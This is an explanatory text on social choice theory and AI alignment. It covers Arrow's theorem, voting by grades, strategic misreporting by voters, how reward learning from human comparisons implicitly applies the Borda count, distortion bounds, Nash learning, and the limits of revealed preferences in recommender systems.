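If people's preferences follow a suitable pattern, majority rule can meet the other four conditions. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in one order, the same for everybody, so that each person likes alternatives less the further they lie to either side of her favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The median voter's favourite, which has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other, comes first. This is why level 5 won when three people with favourites of 2, 5 and 9 chose how heavily a chatbot should warn its users.

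With three alternatives and no ties, a profile is single-peaked exactly when at least one alternative is nobody's last choice. The 100 people's profile is single-peaked because nobody ranks the reply with warnings last. Priya, Tom and Sara each rank a different reply last, so their profile is not single-peaked.

With an even number of voters, majority preference can fail to be transitive even when the profile is single-peaked. If one voter ranks C over A over B and the other ranks B over C over A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. A designer can prevent this by adding a fictional voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, although this voter will break every tie.

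The guarantee holds only as long as people's preferences fit the pattern. A designer can't make them fit, although some researchers report that discussion brings preferences closer to it. The pattern also has to cover all the alternatives, because if people may rank even three of them in any way they like, Arrow's theorem applies to those three. Chatbot replies differ in tone, accuracy, length and caution, so they are unlikely to fit along a single line.

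### Giving up a complete ranking

Arrow later defended transitivity on the grounds that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. Priya, Tom and Sara had this problem when the order of votes determined the winner. But a weaker requirement, that strict preferences be transitive even if ties are not, is enough to prevent it. One rule that meets this requirement ranks x above y if everyone prefers x, and otherwise declares a tie. For the 100 people, this rule ranks B above C, and A ties with both.

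Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then showed that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block any result they oppose. If the oligarchy includes everyone, as in the example, any one person can prevent the group from ranking one alternative above another. If it doesn't, the people outside it can never overrule its members.

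Giving up consistency between choices doesn't remove the problem either. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen reports that he proved a similar impossibility without requiring any internal consistency.

A group could instead leave some alternatives unranked. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, take Arrow's theorem to show that no general method can produce a complete set of social preferences without a dictator. This overstates the result, since the Borda count produces one without a dictator by violating independence. They argue that an AI system should follow the comparisons on which people agree, such as that saving lives is good. Where people disagree, society may let the system's operator choose, or use political institutions to settle the matter.

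Korinek and Balwit also suggest relaxing universal agreement to near-universal agreement so that the system has more comparisons to follow, but this can bring back cycles. Suppose ten people rank ten alternatives. The first person ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten people prefer alternative 1 to 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on until nine prefer 10 to 1. A 90% threshold does not guarantee consistent instructions.

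### Grades

Arrow's framework takes only rankings as input, but people can also grade alternatives. Someone who grades A "good" and B "terrible" reveals more than someone who only ranks A above B. Priya, Tom and Sara might grade the three replies like this, without changing their rankings.

| | Priya | Tom | Sara | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
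| B | good | excellent | poor | good |
| C | poor | acceptable | excellent | acceptable |

B has the highest median grade, so it wins, and the cycle disappears. With an odd number of voters, ranking alternatives by their median grades meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Independence now means that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on their own grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into majority judgment, a voting method that also breaks ties such as the one between A and C. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover voting by grades and that grades change "the nature of voting".

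Grading also has drawbacks. Priya and Sara both prefer A to B, so the median overrules a majority even when only these two replies are being compared. The grades must also mean roughly the same thing to everyone. The philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. If annotators grade each reply by comparing it with the others on the screen, adding or removing C can still change the grades of A and B.

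### Comparing strength of preference across people

A more ambitious approach is to measure how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Sen showed that this doesn't help unless the measurements are comparable between people. In one of the earlier examples, the 51 gave A a 10 and B a 9, while the 49 gave B a 10 and A a 0. B won by 949 points to 510. If the two groups' scales aren't comparable, we could multiply all the scores of the 51 by ten, and A would win by 5,100 to 5,080. A rule that must give the same result after any such rescaling can't use the numbers, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

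Comparisons between people remove the impossibility, even if they show only who is worse off than whom. A rule could then choose the alternative under which the worst-off person does best, in line with a principle that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for the design of society. If the scores are comparable, B wins by this standard, because nobody gives it less than 9.

Adding up satisfaction requires more information, but rough comparisons are often enough. Sen observes that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even without an exact scale for everyone. In the example, B has the larger total unless a point represents over 9.6 times as much satisfaction for the 51 as for the 49. Someone who finds that implausible can choose B without knowing the exact ratio.

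In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up individual utilities. His theorem concerns lotteries, such as an even chance of reply A or reply C. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the collective ranking is based on expected utility, with its own utility function W, and that it places two lotteries equal if everyone is indifferent between them. W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, W = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, plus perhaps a constant.

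The assumption about indifference means that W can depend only on people's utilities. W and the individual utilities all average over lotteries, so the value of W for an even mixture of two outcomes must be halfway between its values for each. Only a weighted sum, with or without a constant, always meets this condition. If the collective ranking must also favour any lottery that some people prefer and nobody opposes, every weight is positive.

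Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Giving everyone equal weight still requires a common scale. Maskin notes the common criticism that the utilities come from people's attitudes to risk, which aren't the same as the strength of their preferences. The economist Peter Diamond objected to using expected utility for the collective ranking. If only one of two equally needy patients can have a kidney, the theorem implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one of them, although many people think the coin is fairer.

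### When voters misreport their preferences

The discussion so far has assumed that people report their true preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies when voters may lie. It covers rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, accept any rankings, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Every such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

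Suppose three annotators use the Borda count to choose among four replies, with three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. The first annotator ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 8 points to A's 7. But if the first annotator submits A, C, D, B instead, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

Large groups can do the same. If the 51 people who prefer A submit the ranking A over C over B, then A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98. B falls from first to last, and the 51 get their favourite. But C, the refusal, which they like least, loses by only two points. When critics pointed out this weakness, Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his method for honest people.

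Scores make lying easier, because voters can benefit from exaggerating even when there are only two alternatives. If the 51 lower their score for B from 9 to 0, A wins by 510 points to 490. Once both camps exaggerate like this, the totals reflect only how many people are on each side.

Voters gain nothing by lying under majority rule between two alternatives, since a false vote can only help the side they oppose. Single-peaked preferences also help when the group chooses the median. If three people favour warning levels of 2, 5 and 9, the person who favours 9 gains nothing by claiming to want 10, because the median stays at 5. If the group took the average instead, the same lie would raise the level from about 5.3 to 5.7.

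The theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying, but not how often they can spot the opportunity. A paid annotator who will never use the chatbot has little reason to look for one. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, eight institutions each want a prominent place in a chatbot for university applicants, which gives them much more reason to look.

### Systems that output scores or probabilities

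A reward model's scores always form a complete and transitive ranking, and training produces scores whatever the annotators answer, so the first two of Arrow's conditions hold automatically. Developers will normally want to keep the Pareto condition and avoid a dictator. If the scores depend only on people's rankings, developers must then give up independence, which means the scores of two responses will sometimes depend on which others the annotators saw. More data or a larger network cannot change this.

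A chatbot that chooses among replies at random doesn't need to rank them, so lotteries offer another way out of Arrow's theorem because they can drop social ordering. But if the chatbot simply makes higher-scoring replies more likely, its probabilities still imply a ranking. A system that must select one action, like the car that brakes or swerves, also doesn't need a full ranking, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

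In real training data, each annotator judges only a few of the possible responses. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models this as a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. If every issue has two possible outcomes and the sample is large enough, choosing the available policy that agrees with the most sampled votes comes close to the best result for the whole population. With three or more outcomes and no limit on the collective rankings the system may return, Qiu proves an impossibility like Arrow's, using probabilistic versions of the Pareto condition and independence, plus a convergence condition. If the rankings are limited, the impossibility depends on whether the permitted ones have a certain cyclic structure.

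### Can an AI system be aligned with everyone?

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule meets all five of its conditions. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from it that there is no unique voting rule for training a language model while treating all annotators equally. But the theorem doesn't concern how many acceptable rules there are, and a developer who replaces independence with Maskin's conditions is left with exactly one. Mishra also omits unrestricted domain from the list of conditions. The theorem is false without it, because majority rule can meet the other conditions when preferences are single-peaked. The paper's stronger claim, that alignment with everyone is impossible, rests on a separate theorem by Sen about individual rights.

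*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines universal moral alignment by a much stricter standard than Arrow's conditions. Every group must find every action that the system might take morally acceptable. The paper argues that this is impossible if groups disagree about at least one action and the system isn't allowed to satisfy them merely by refusing to act. But that much disagreement isn't enough, because the 49 might find reply A unacceptable while all 100 people accept B, and the chatbot could then give B. The impossibility requires a situation in which no permitted action is acceptable to everyone.

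Habib and colleagues also consider this stronger kind of disagreement, in which each group accepts only its own preferred action. They cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to conclude that a system that maximises fairness or welfare will choose each action with equal probability. The theorem is about voters submitting false rankings and does not imply this. Their basic conclusion still holds without the theorem, because no single action can satisfy two groups that each reject everything the other accepts.

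A chatbot can't please everyone when people want incompatible things, and this is true regardless of Arrow's theorem. If one group insists on an answer and another insists on a refusal, any rule, including a dictatorship, will disappoint somebody. The theorem applies once a developer accepts that some people will lose and looks for a fair way to decide between the groups.

Mishra recommends building separate systems for groups with shared values. This removes the need to aggregate preferences across groups, but people within each group will still disagree. A group's system may also affect outsiders who had no part in choosing its goals, such as job applicants screened by an employer's AI. For this reason, Korinek and Balwit distinguish a system that serves its operator from one that takes account of everyone it affects.

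## Which voting rule is hidden in training on human comparisons?

Training a language model on human comparisons applies a voting rule, though developers rarely choose it. Under ideal conditions, standard training applies the Borda count. For the 100 people who ranked three replies about a dangerous hobby, it would favour B, the frank reply with warnings. Other ways of preparing the same data, or of training on it, apply a different rule and can favour A.

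### From comparisons to scores

Let r(y) be the score of response y. If two scores differ by t, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring response with probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is about 73% for t = 1 and 95% for t = 3.

Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss. Each time an annotator prefers y to z, the comparison adds log(1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))) to the loss. This term is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if y scores two points higher, and 2.13 if y scores two points lower, so confident mistakes add the most. When 51 people prefer A to B and 49 prefer B to A, widening the gap in A's favour lowers 51 of these terms and raises the other 49. With only these two replies, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is exactly 51%.

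With three replies, three scores have to fit three percentages, and often no scores fit them all. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores for the 100 people are then 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 49% | 67% |
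| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that two-thirds of people prefer B to A, although a majority prefers A. It has to spread out the scores to account for B's 100 wins over C, which pushes B above A.

Developers then train the language model to maximise its expected score minus the penalty for drift. If the model can adjust its probabilities freely, the best solution is to multiply each response's original probability by e^(s·r(y)) and rescale the results to add up to one, where s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model gives each response a third of the time, s = 1 raises B to 58% and s = 5 raises it to 97%. If the original model gives A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, s = 1 raises B to only 10%. A higher score therefore means a larger proportional increase, but the response with the highest score may not become the most common.

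### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The link to the Borda count holds exactly if the reward model can give each response any score and the developer knows, for every pair of responses y and z, what share of people prefer y to z. The developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to y's average predicted win rate minus its average actual win rate, where both averages run over opponents from the pool.
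2. At the minimum, no small change can reduce the loss, so the two win rates must be equal for every response. The actual win rate is the response's Borda score.
3. The predicted win rate is the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all opponents z. This is the same function of r(y) for every response, and it always rises with r(y).
4. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

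The table confirms this. The model predicts that A beats B 33% of the time and C 69% of the time, an average of 51%, which is A's Borda score. The predictions for B average 74.5% and those for C average 24.5%, also their Borda scores, even though every individual prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the equality in step 2 in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and others have rediscovered it several times since. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some strongly support and others strongly oppose. Critics object that Borda therefore rewards bland responses.

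### Replacing the answers with majority labels

Some developers collect several answers to each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. For the 100 people, the labels are then A over B, A over C and B over C. The 51–49 splits count as much as the unanimous vote. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

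With these labels, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gaps between the scores always reduces it. Developers can add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing their order.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have used majority labels in this way, treating the minority's answers as noise. When annotators disagree about values, using majority labels replaces one voting rule with another, and in this example it changes the winner.

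### Near-duplicates

Suppose C is a copy of B with a spelling mistake, rather than a refusal. The 51 people still rank A over B over C, and the 49 still rank B over C over A. With only A and B in the data, the model scores A 0.04 above B. Adding the copy puts B 0.71 above A, because the model treats B's 100 wins over the copy as evidence that B is a better reply overall.

Any rule that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives can change how it ranks two responses when a third is added, but here the added response is only another version of an existing answer. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so the number in the data may depend more on how developers sampled responses than on what people want.

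The example assumes that everyone notices the mistake. If nobody does, and people split evenly between B and its copy, B's Borda score is only 0.495 and A stays ahead with 0.51. But copies that people can't tell apart can still change the winner when the pool contains a third kind of reply. Suppose C is again a refusal. A does one percentage point better than B against any version of A or B, while B does 49 points better than A against refusals. A therefore wins only if refusals make up less than 2% of the pool. If the pool contains one refusal and 99 versions of A and B, adding two paraphrases of the refusal changes the winner from A to B.

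Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response similar enough to an existing one hardly changes any score. They prove that standard reward learning lacks this property and propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison is then weighted by the product of its two responses' weights.

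In their illustration, the space is a unit square, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The response at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 to its left reduces this to 0.025, while the copy gets about 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. Similarly, three paraphrased refusals would have about the same total weight as one.

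Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions of the city's romance scored highest on average until the researchers added near-copies to the data, after which descriptions of its art scored highest. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies. The researchers chose this case to show the problem, so it provides no evidence of how often near-copies distort real training data.

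The guarantee also assumes that people value similar responses almost equally. That assumption fails if everyone notices the spelling mistake. Giving A half the weight, and B and its copy a quarter each, would still leave B ahead by 0.62 to 0.505. The method needs a suitable measure of similarity, because a computer may treat two replies that differ only by the word "not" as near-duplicates even though they give opposite advice.

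### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count always respects unanimous preferences, since a response that everyone prefers to another gets a higher score. Real reward models can violate unanimous preferences because training can't set each score separately. These models calculate scores from features of the text, so they can score new responses, but changing one score also changes others.

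Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training with a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can produce a model that scores one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

The table simplifies their example. Four replies vary in detail and warmth. A 60% majority values each reply at its detail plus its warmth. The other 40% care only about detail and prefer less of it. Each person compares every pair and always picks the reply they value more.

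| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.329 |
| F | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.327 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.606 |

Everyone prefers F to E, but the model ranks E above F because its learned score is about 0.28 times detail plus 0.05 times warmth. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and those pairs differ much more in their features. The weights that best fit these disagreements put more weight on detail, and F has slightly less detail than E. Correcting the order of E and F would barely reduce the loss, so the disagreements determine the weights. The model also contradicts the majority's ranking, although equal weights on detail and warmth would have reproduced it exactly.

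Majority labels don't solve the problem in general. Ge and colleagues prove that, with scores of this kind, any rule that uses only the majority's choices will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They design another rule that follows unanimous preferences and also matches the majority's ranking when a permitted score can reproduce that ranking. But this rule is a combinatorial procedure, whereas developers normally train reward models by minimising a loss.

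A more flexible reward model can still overrule a preference that everyone shares, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. For polynomial scores of any fixed degree, they construct data on which the best-fitting model does this. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters must stay within certain limits. A larger model may handle a particular dataset correctly but will fail on other data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

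They also find conditions under which training respects unanimous preferences. The score must again be a weighted sum of features, and at least two voters must want different things. If we treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's, the arrows must also have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Covering all directions equally is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers could rescale the arrows to the same length, then reweight the data or collect more comparisons to cover the neglected directions.

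Even then, the model can contradict a majority ranking that it could have reproduced. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a fault. If two groups want different weights, a model that follows the majority switches completely from one group's weights to the other's when support passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

Thousands of annotators will rarely all agree on a comparison, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters to show how the problem could matter in practice. If a developer trains a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, a reply that is less helpful and more harmful than another could still get the higher score.

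### What comparisons hide about welfare

A developer might want to maximise people's average satisfaction, or utility. Rankings don't record strength of preference, but inconsistent answers can reveal something about it. Someone who barely prefers A to B will sometimes pick B, but will do so very rarely if the preference is strong.

Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, picking y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). The number η measures how reliably people pick the response they like more. With η = 5, they pick it 62% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99.3% when the difference is 1.

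This can separate cases with the same rankings. In an earlier example, the 51 gave A a 10 and B a 9, while the 49 gave B a 10 and A a 0. If we divide these scores by ten and set η = 5, B beats A in about 68% of comparisons, because the 51 often pick B and the 49 almost never pick A. In the other example, the 51 cared far more than the 49, and A would win about 64% of the time. In both cases, the winner also has the higher total score.

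Other populations remain indistinguishable. In this table, 20 people have a strong preference and 80 have a weak preference the other way.

| | Utility of A to the 20 | Utility of B to the 20 | Utility of A to the 80 | Utility of B to the 80 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Second population | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

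With η = 5 and the small utility set at 0.1007, A wins half of all comparisons in both populations. In the first, the 20 pick A almost every time and the 80 pick it about 38% of the time. The second is the same with A and B swapped. A developer who gets one answer from each person sees an even split either way, and asking more people would not change that, even though A is much better for the first population and B for the second.

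This happens because σ flattens out. Once someone picks A 99% of the time, a stronger preference can hardly change their answers. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if utilities can be arbitrarily large, a method's estimate of the average can be wrong by any amount, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data.

### How much welfare can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss using distortion, a concept from social choice theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, between the highest average utility that any policy (a set of probabilities for giving each response) could achieve and the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 3 means it may achieve only a third of the possible utility.

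If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof uses a population like the first one above, with a small minority who love one response and a majority who slightly prefer all the others. Every comparison is an even split, so a method can only guess which response the minority loves.

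Standard reward learning without a penalty for drift chooses the Borda winner. For large η, its distortion is at least about η and at most of order η², but the exact growth rate is unknown. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves the best possible distortion guarantee exactly.

| η | Chance of picking the better response if utilities differ by 0.1 | Chance if they differ by 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
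|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because perfectly reliable people always pick the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Their answers therefore contain no information about how strong their preferences are.

The penalty for drift can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, one of which is common in the comparison data but almost never produced by the original model. Most people love this response, but the penalty prevents the model from using it much, so the model must choose mainly between the other two. Their scores depend mostly on their comparisons with the common response. A tiny minority who love one of the two can therefore give it the higher score, although almost everyone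 slightly prefers the other. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with η. Distortion can be unlimited if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Nash learning's guarantee still holds in these cases, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the original model.

This example relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the original model's output. Nobody knows whether standard training can do so badly when the two match. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard training in this analysis. The results without a penalty also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes.

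All these bounds assume that utilities are comparable between people, that everyone has the same η, and that average utility is the right goal. The upper bounds also assume enough data to know every win rate, and a policy that can assign any probability to any response. The assumption about η is especially doubtful. A careless annotator with strong preferences can give the same answers as a careful one with weak preferences, and the model would treat them alike. The bounds also describe the worst-case population, so they don't show how much welfare is lost through training in practice.

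### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning is based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each response a probability instead of picking a single winner. Each such set of probabilities is a lottery. The margin of y over z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or higher. So if we draw one response from a maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, people on average prefer the first at least as often as the second.

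We can also describe this as a game in which two players each choose a response and the winner receives the margin. A maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average, and every such game has one. For Priya, Tom and Sara, whose preferences form a Condorcet cycle, the game is rock, paper, scissors, and the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one-third.

Nash learning applies this idea to whole language models. It trains a model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any permitted rival. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself, and training penalizes both sides for drift. The method doesn't need to give each response a single score, so cycles in people's preferences cause no difficulty.

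The guarantee on distortion follows from one inequality. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. For any two responses x and y, the share of people who prefer x to y, minus one half, is at most η(U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)), where ℓ = (1 − e^(−η))/(2η(1 + e^(−η))). The same inequality holds for averages over policies. Now let x be the Nash policy and y the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, so the expression in brackets can't be negative. The best policy's utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy, and no method can guarantee a smaller factor. A Borda winner may lose a direct vote against the best response, so the proof for the Borda count has to compare both with the rest of the pool. That proof uses a similar inequality twice, which squares the factor.

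Despite this guarantee, maximal lotteries can be harsh on minorities. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. For the 100 people, that is reply A, the favourite of 51, so the other 49 always get the reply they like least. The lottery mixes responses only to deal with cycles and ties, not to share the outcome between groups.

The result for the 100 people doesn't contradict the guarantee, because they always choose according to their rankings, which corresponds to an infinite η, and the guarantee is vacuous in that case. If η were 5 and the 51 only slightly preferred A, as in the earlier example, B would win most comparisons and the lottery would choose B. So the minority's strong preference helps only if the majority answers inconsistently enough to show how little they care.

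Maximal lotteries also handle exact duplicates better, because these don't affect the result. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change it, however similar they are.

### Asking each person more than once

Developers can learn more by asking each person a second question and recording which answers came from the same person. If everyone were indifferent between A and B, about half would give the same answer when asked twice. In both populations in the table of utilities, about 62% would. Developers can therefore distinguish indifference from a real division by repeating the question, though they still can't distinguish the two populations, which are mirror images.

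Asking each person to compare a second, different set of responses can reveal more. For models in which people's utilities depend on known features of the responses, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. They also report that asking people to pick the best of three responses can provide similar information. How long people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

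Once developers know the distribution of preferences, they can pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who maximises the product of people's utilities would choose the first. A developer with only one comparison from each person could not tell which response a more egalitarian goal favours.

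The extra answers help only if the training method uses the link between them. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each person makes, their lower limit still applies to any method that gives at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every pairwise majority vote. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. In the worst case, the response that loses every vote has the highest average utility because a small minority loves it.

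## Do observed choices show what people want?

Recommender systems and reward models learn from what people click, watch or pick. Using these choices to decide for a group assumes that each person's choices show what that person wants, an assumption economists call revealed preference. It is reasonable for a weekly grocery order but much weaker for a video feed late at night, and collecting more people's choices does not make it more reliable.

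### What the assumption requires

Leah opens a video app after work. It offers her a piano lesson and a clip of two celebrities arguing, and she picks the clip. Her choice reveals her preference only if she knew what else she could watch and had enough self-control to act on what she wanted. For tonight's choice to predict tomorrow's, her preferences must also be stable.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, contrast revealed preferences with considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. People often lack these, so their actual choices can differ from their considered preferences.

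The options Leah sees also depend on the app. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured participants' preferences and then had them choose with the help of personalised recommendations. Participants chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm optimised only for their utility. So a platform that learns from choices is partly learning from its own earlier recommendations.

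Leah may also have no preference between the two videos, although the app will record a preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

Most systems that learn from people's choices allow for some mistakes. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the number η represents how reliably people pick the option they like more. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging small probabilities or choosing differently when someone rewords the question. Unlike random slips, these mistakes don't tend to cancel out over many choices.

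### Different kinds of preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "elicited preferences" for any preferences that developers collect to train a system, whether observed or stated. They distinguish these from welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, and from all-things-considered preferences, which also reflect moral and social reasons. Leah's preferences could differ across all three categories.

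| Kind of preference | Leah's preference | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The clip | She tapped on it. |
| Stated | The lesson | She told a survey that she wants to see more lessons. |
| Welfare | The clip | She is exhausted, and a laugh will do her more good tonight than practice. |
| All-things-considered | The lesson | Someone filmed the argument in secret, and she thinks nobody should profit from that. |

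In this case, Leah's survey answer is a worse guide to her welfare than her tap, but a better guide to her overall view. Which kind of preference to aggregate should depend on the purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. If most say yes, that is evidence that they would enjoy it, but it doesn't show that they think developers should build it.

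Developers often ask annotators which of two responses follows the instructions better, and an annotator can answer that without wanting either response for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore regard these answers as judgements about a standard, which may not carry over to other tasks.

### The inversion problem

A system that learns from behaviour has to infer what someone wanted from what they did. Different mental states can produce the same behaviour, a difficulty known as the inversion problem. A clip might play to the end because Leah loves it, because it horrifies her, or because she has fallen asleep.

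The problem remains even with unlimited data on Leah's choices. Suppose she picks the clip over the lesson 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits this if the clip's utility is 1 point higher and η is 2, or if it is half a point higher and η is 4. It also fits if the lesson's utility is 1 point higher and η is −2, which would mean that she usually picks what she likes less. Her choices alone can't rule out this last explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

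Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, according to a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this result and suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system could then give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. But this assumption has to come from psychology, because choices alone can't confirm it.

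### When more engagement means less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly finished a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to move it out of reach.

The model represents each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the current video. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones in the model.

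- While system 2 is interested, each video gives it an average value of v. After each video, it stays interested with probability q.
- Each video costs W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead.
- After each video, system 1 wants another with probability p. The user then watches the next video whether or not system 2 wants to.

If the user opens the app, the expected number of videos T and the expected net value S are

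E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the videos that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the extra ones that the user watches on impulse after system 2 wants to stop. If the expected net value is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table shows examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
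|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both keep the user watching for 14 videos, but the second is worth seven times as much to her. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, engagement rises until the user gains nothing from her visits, and then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, engagement is always highest where the user's net value is zero.

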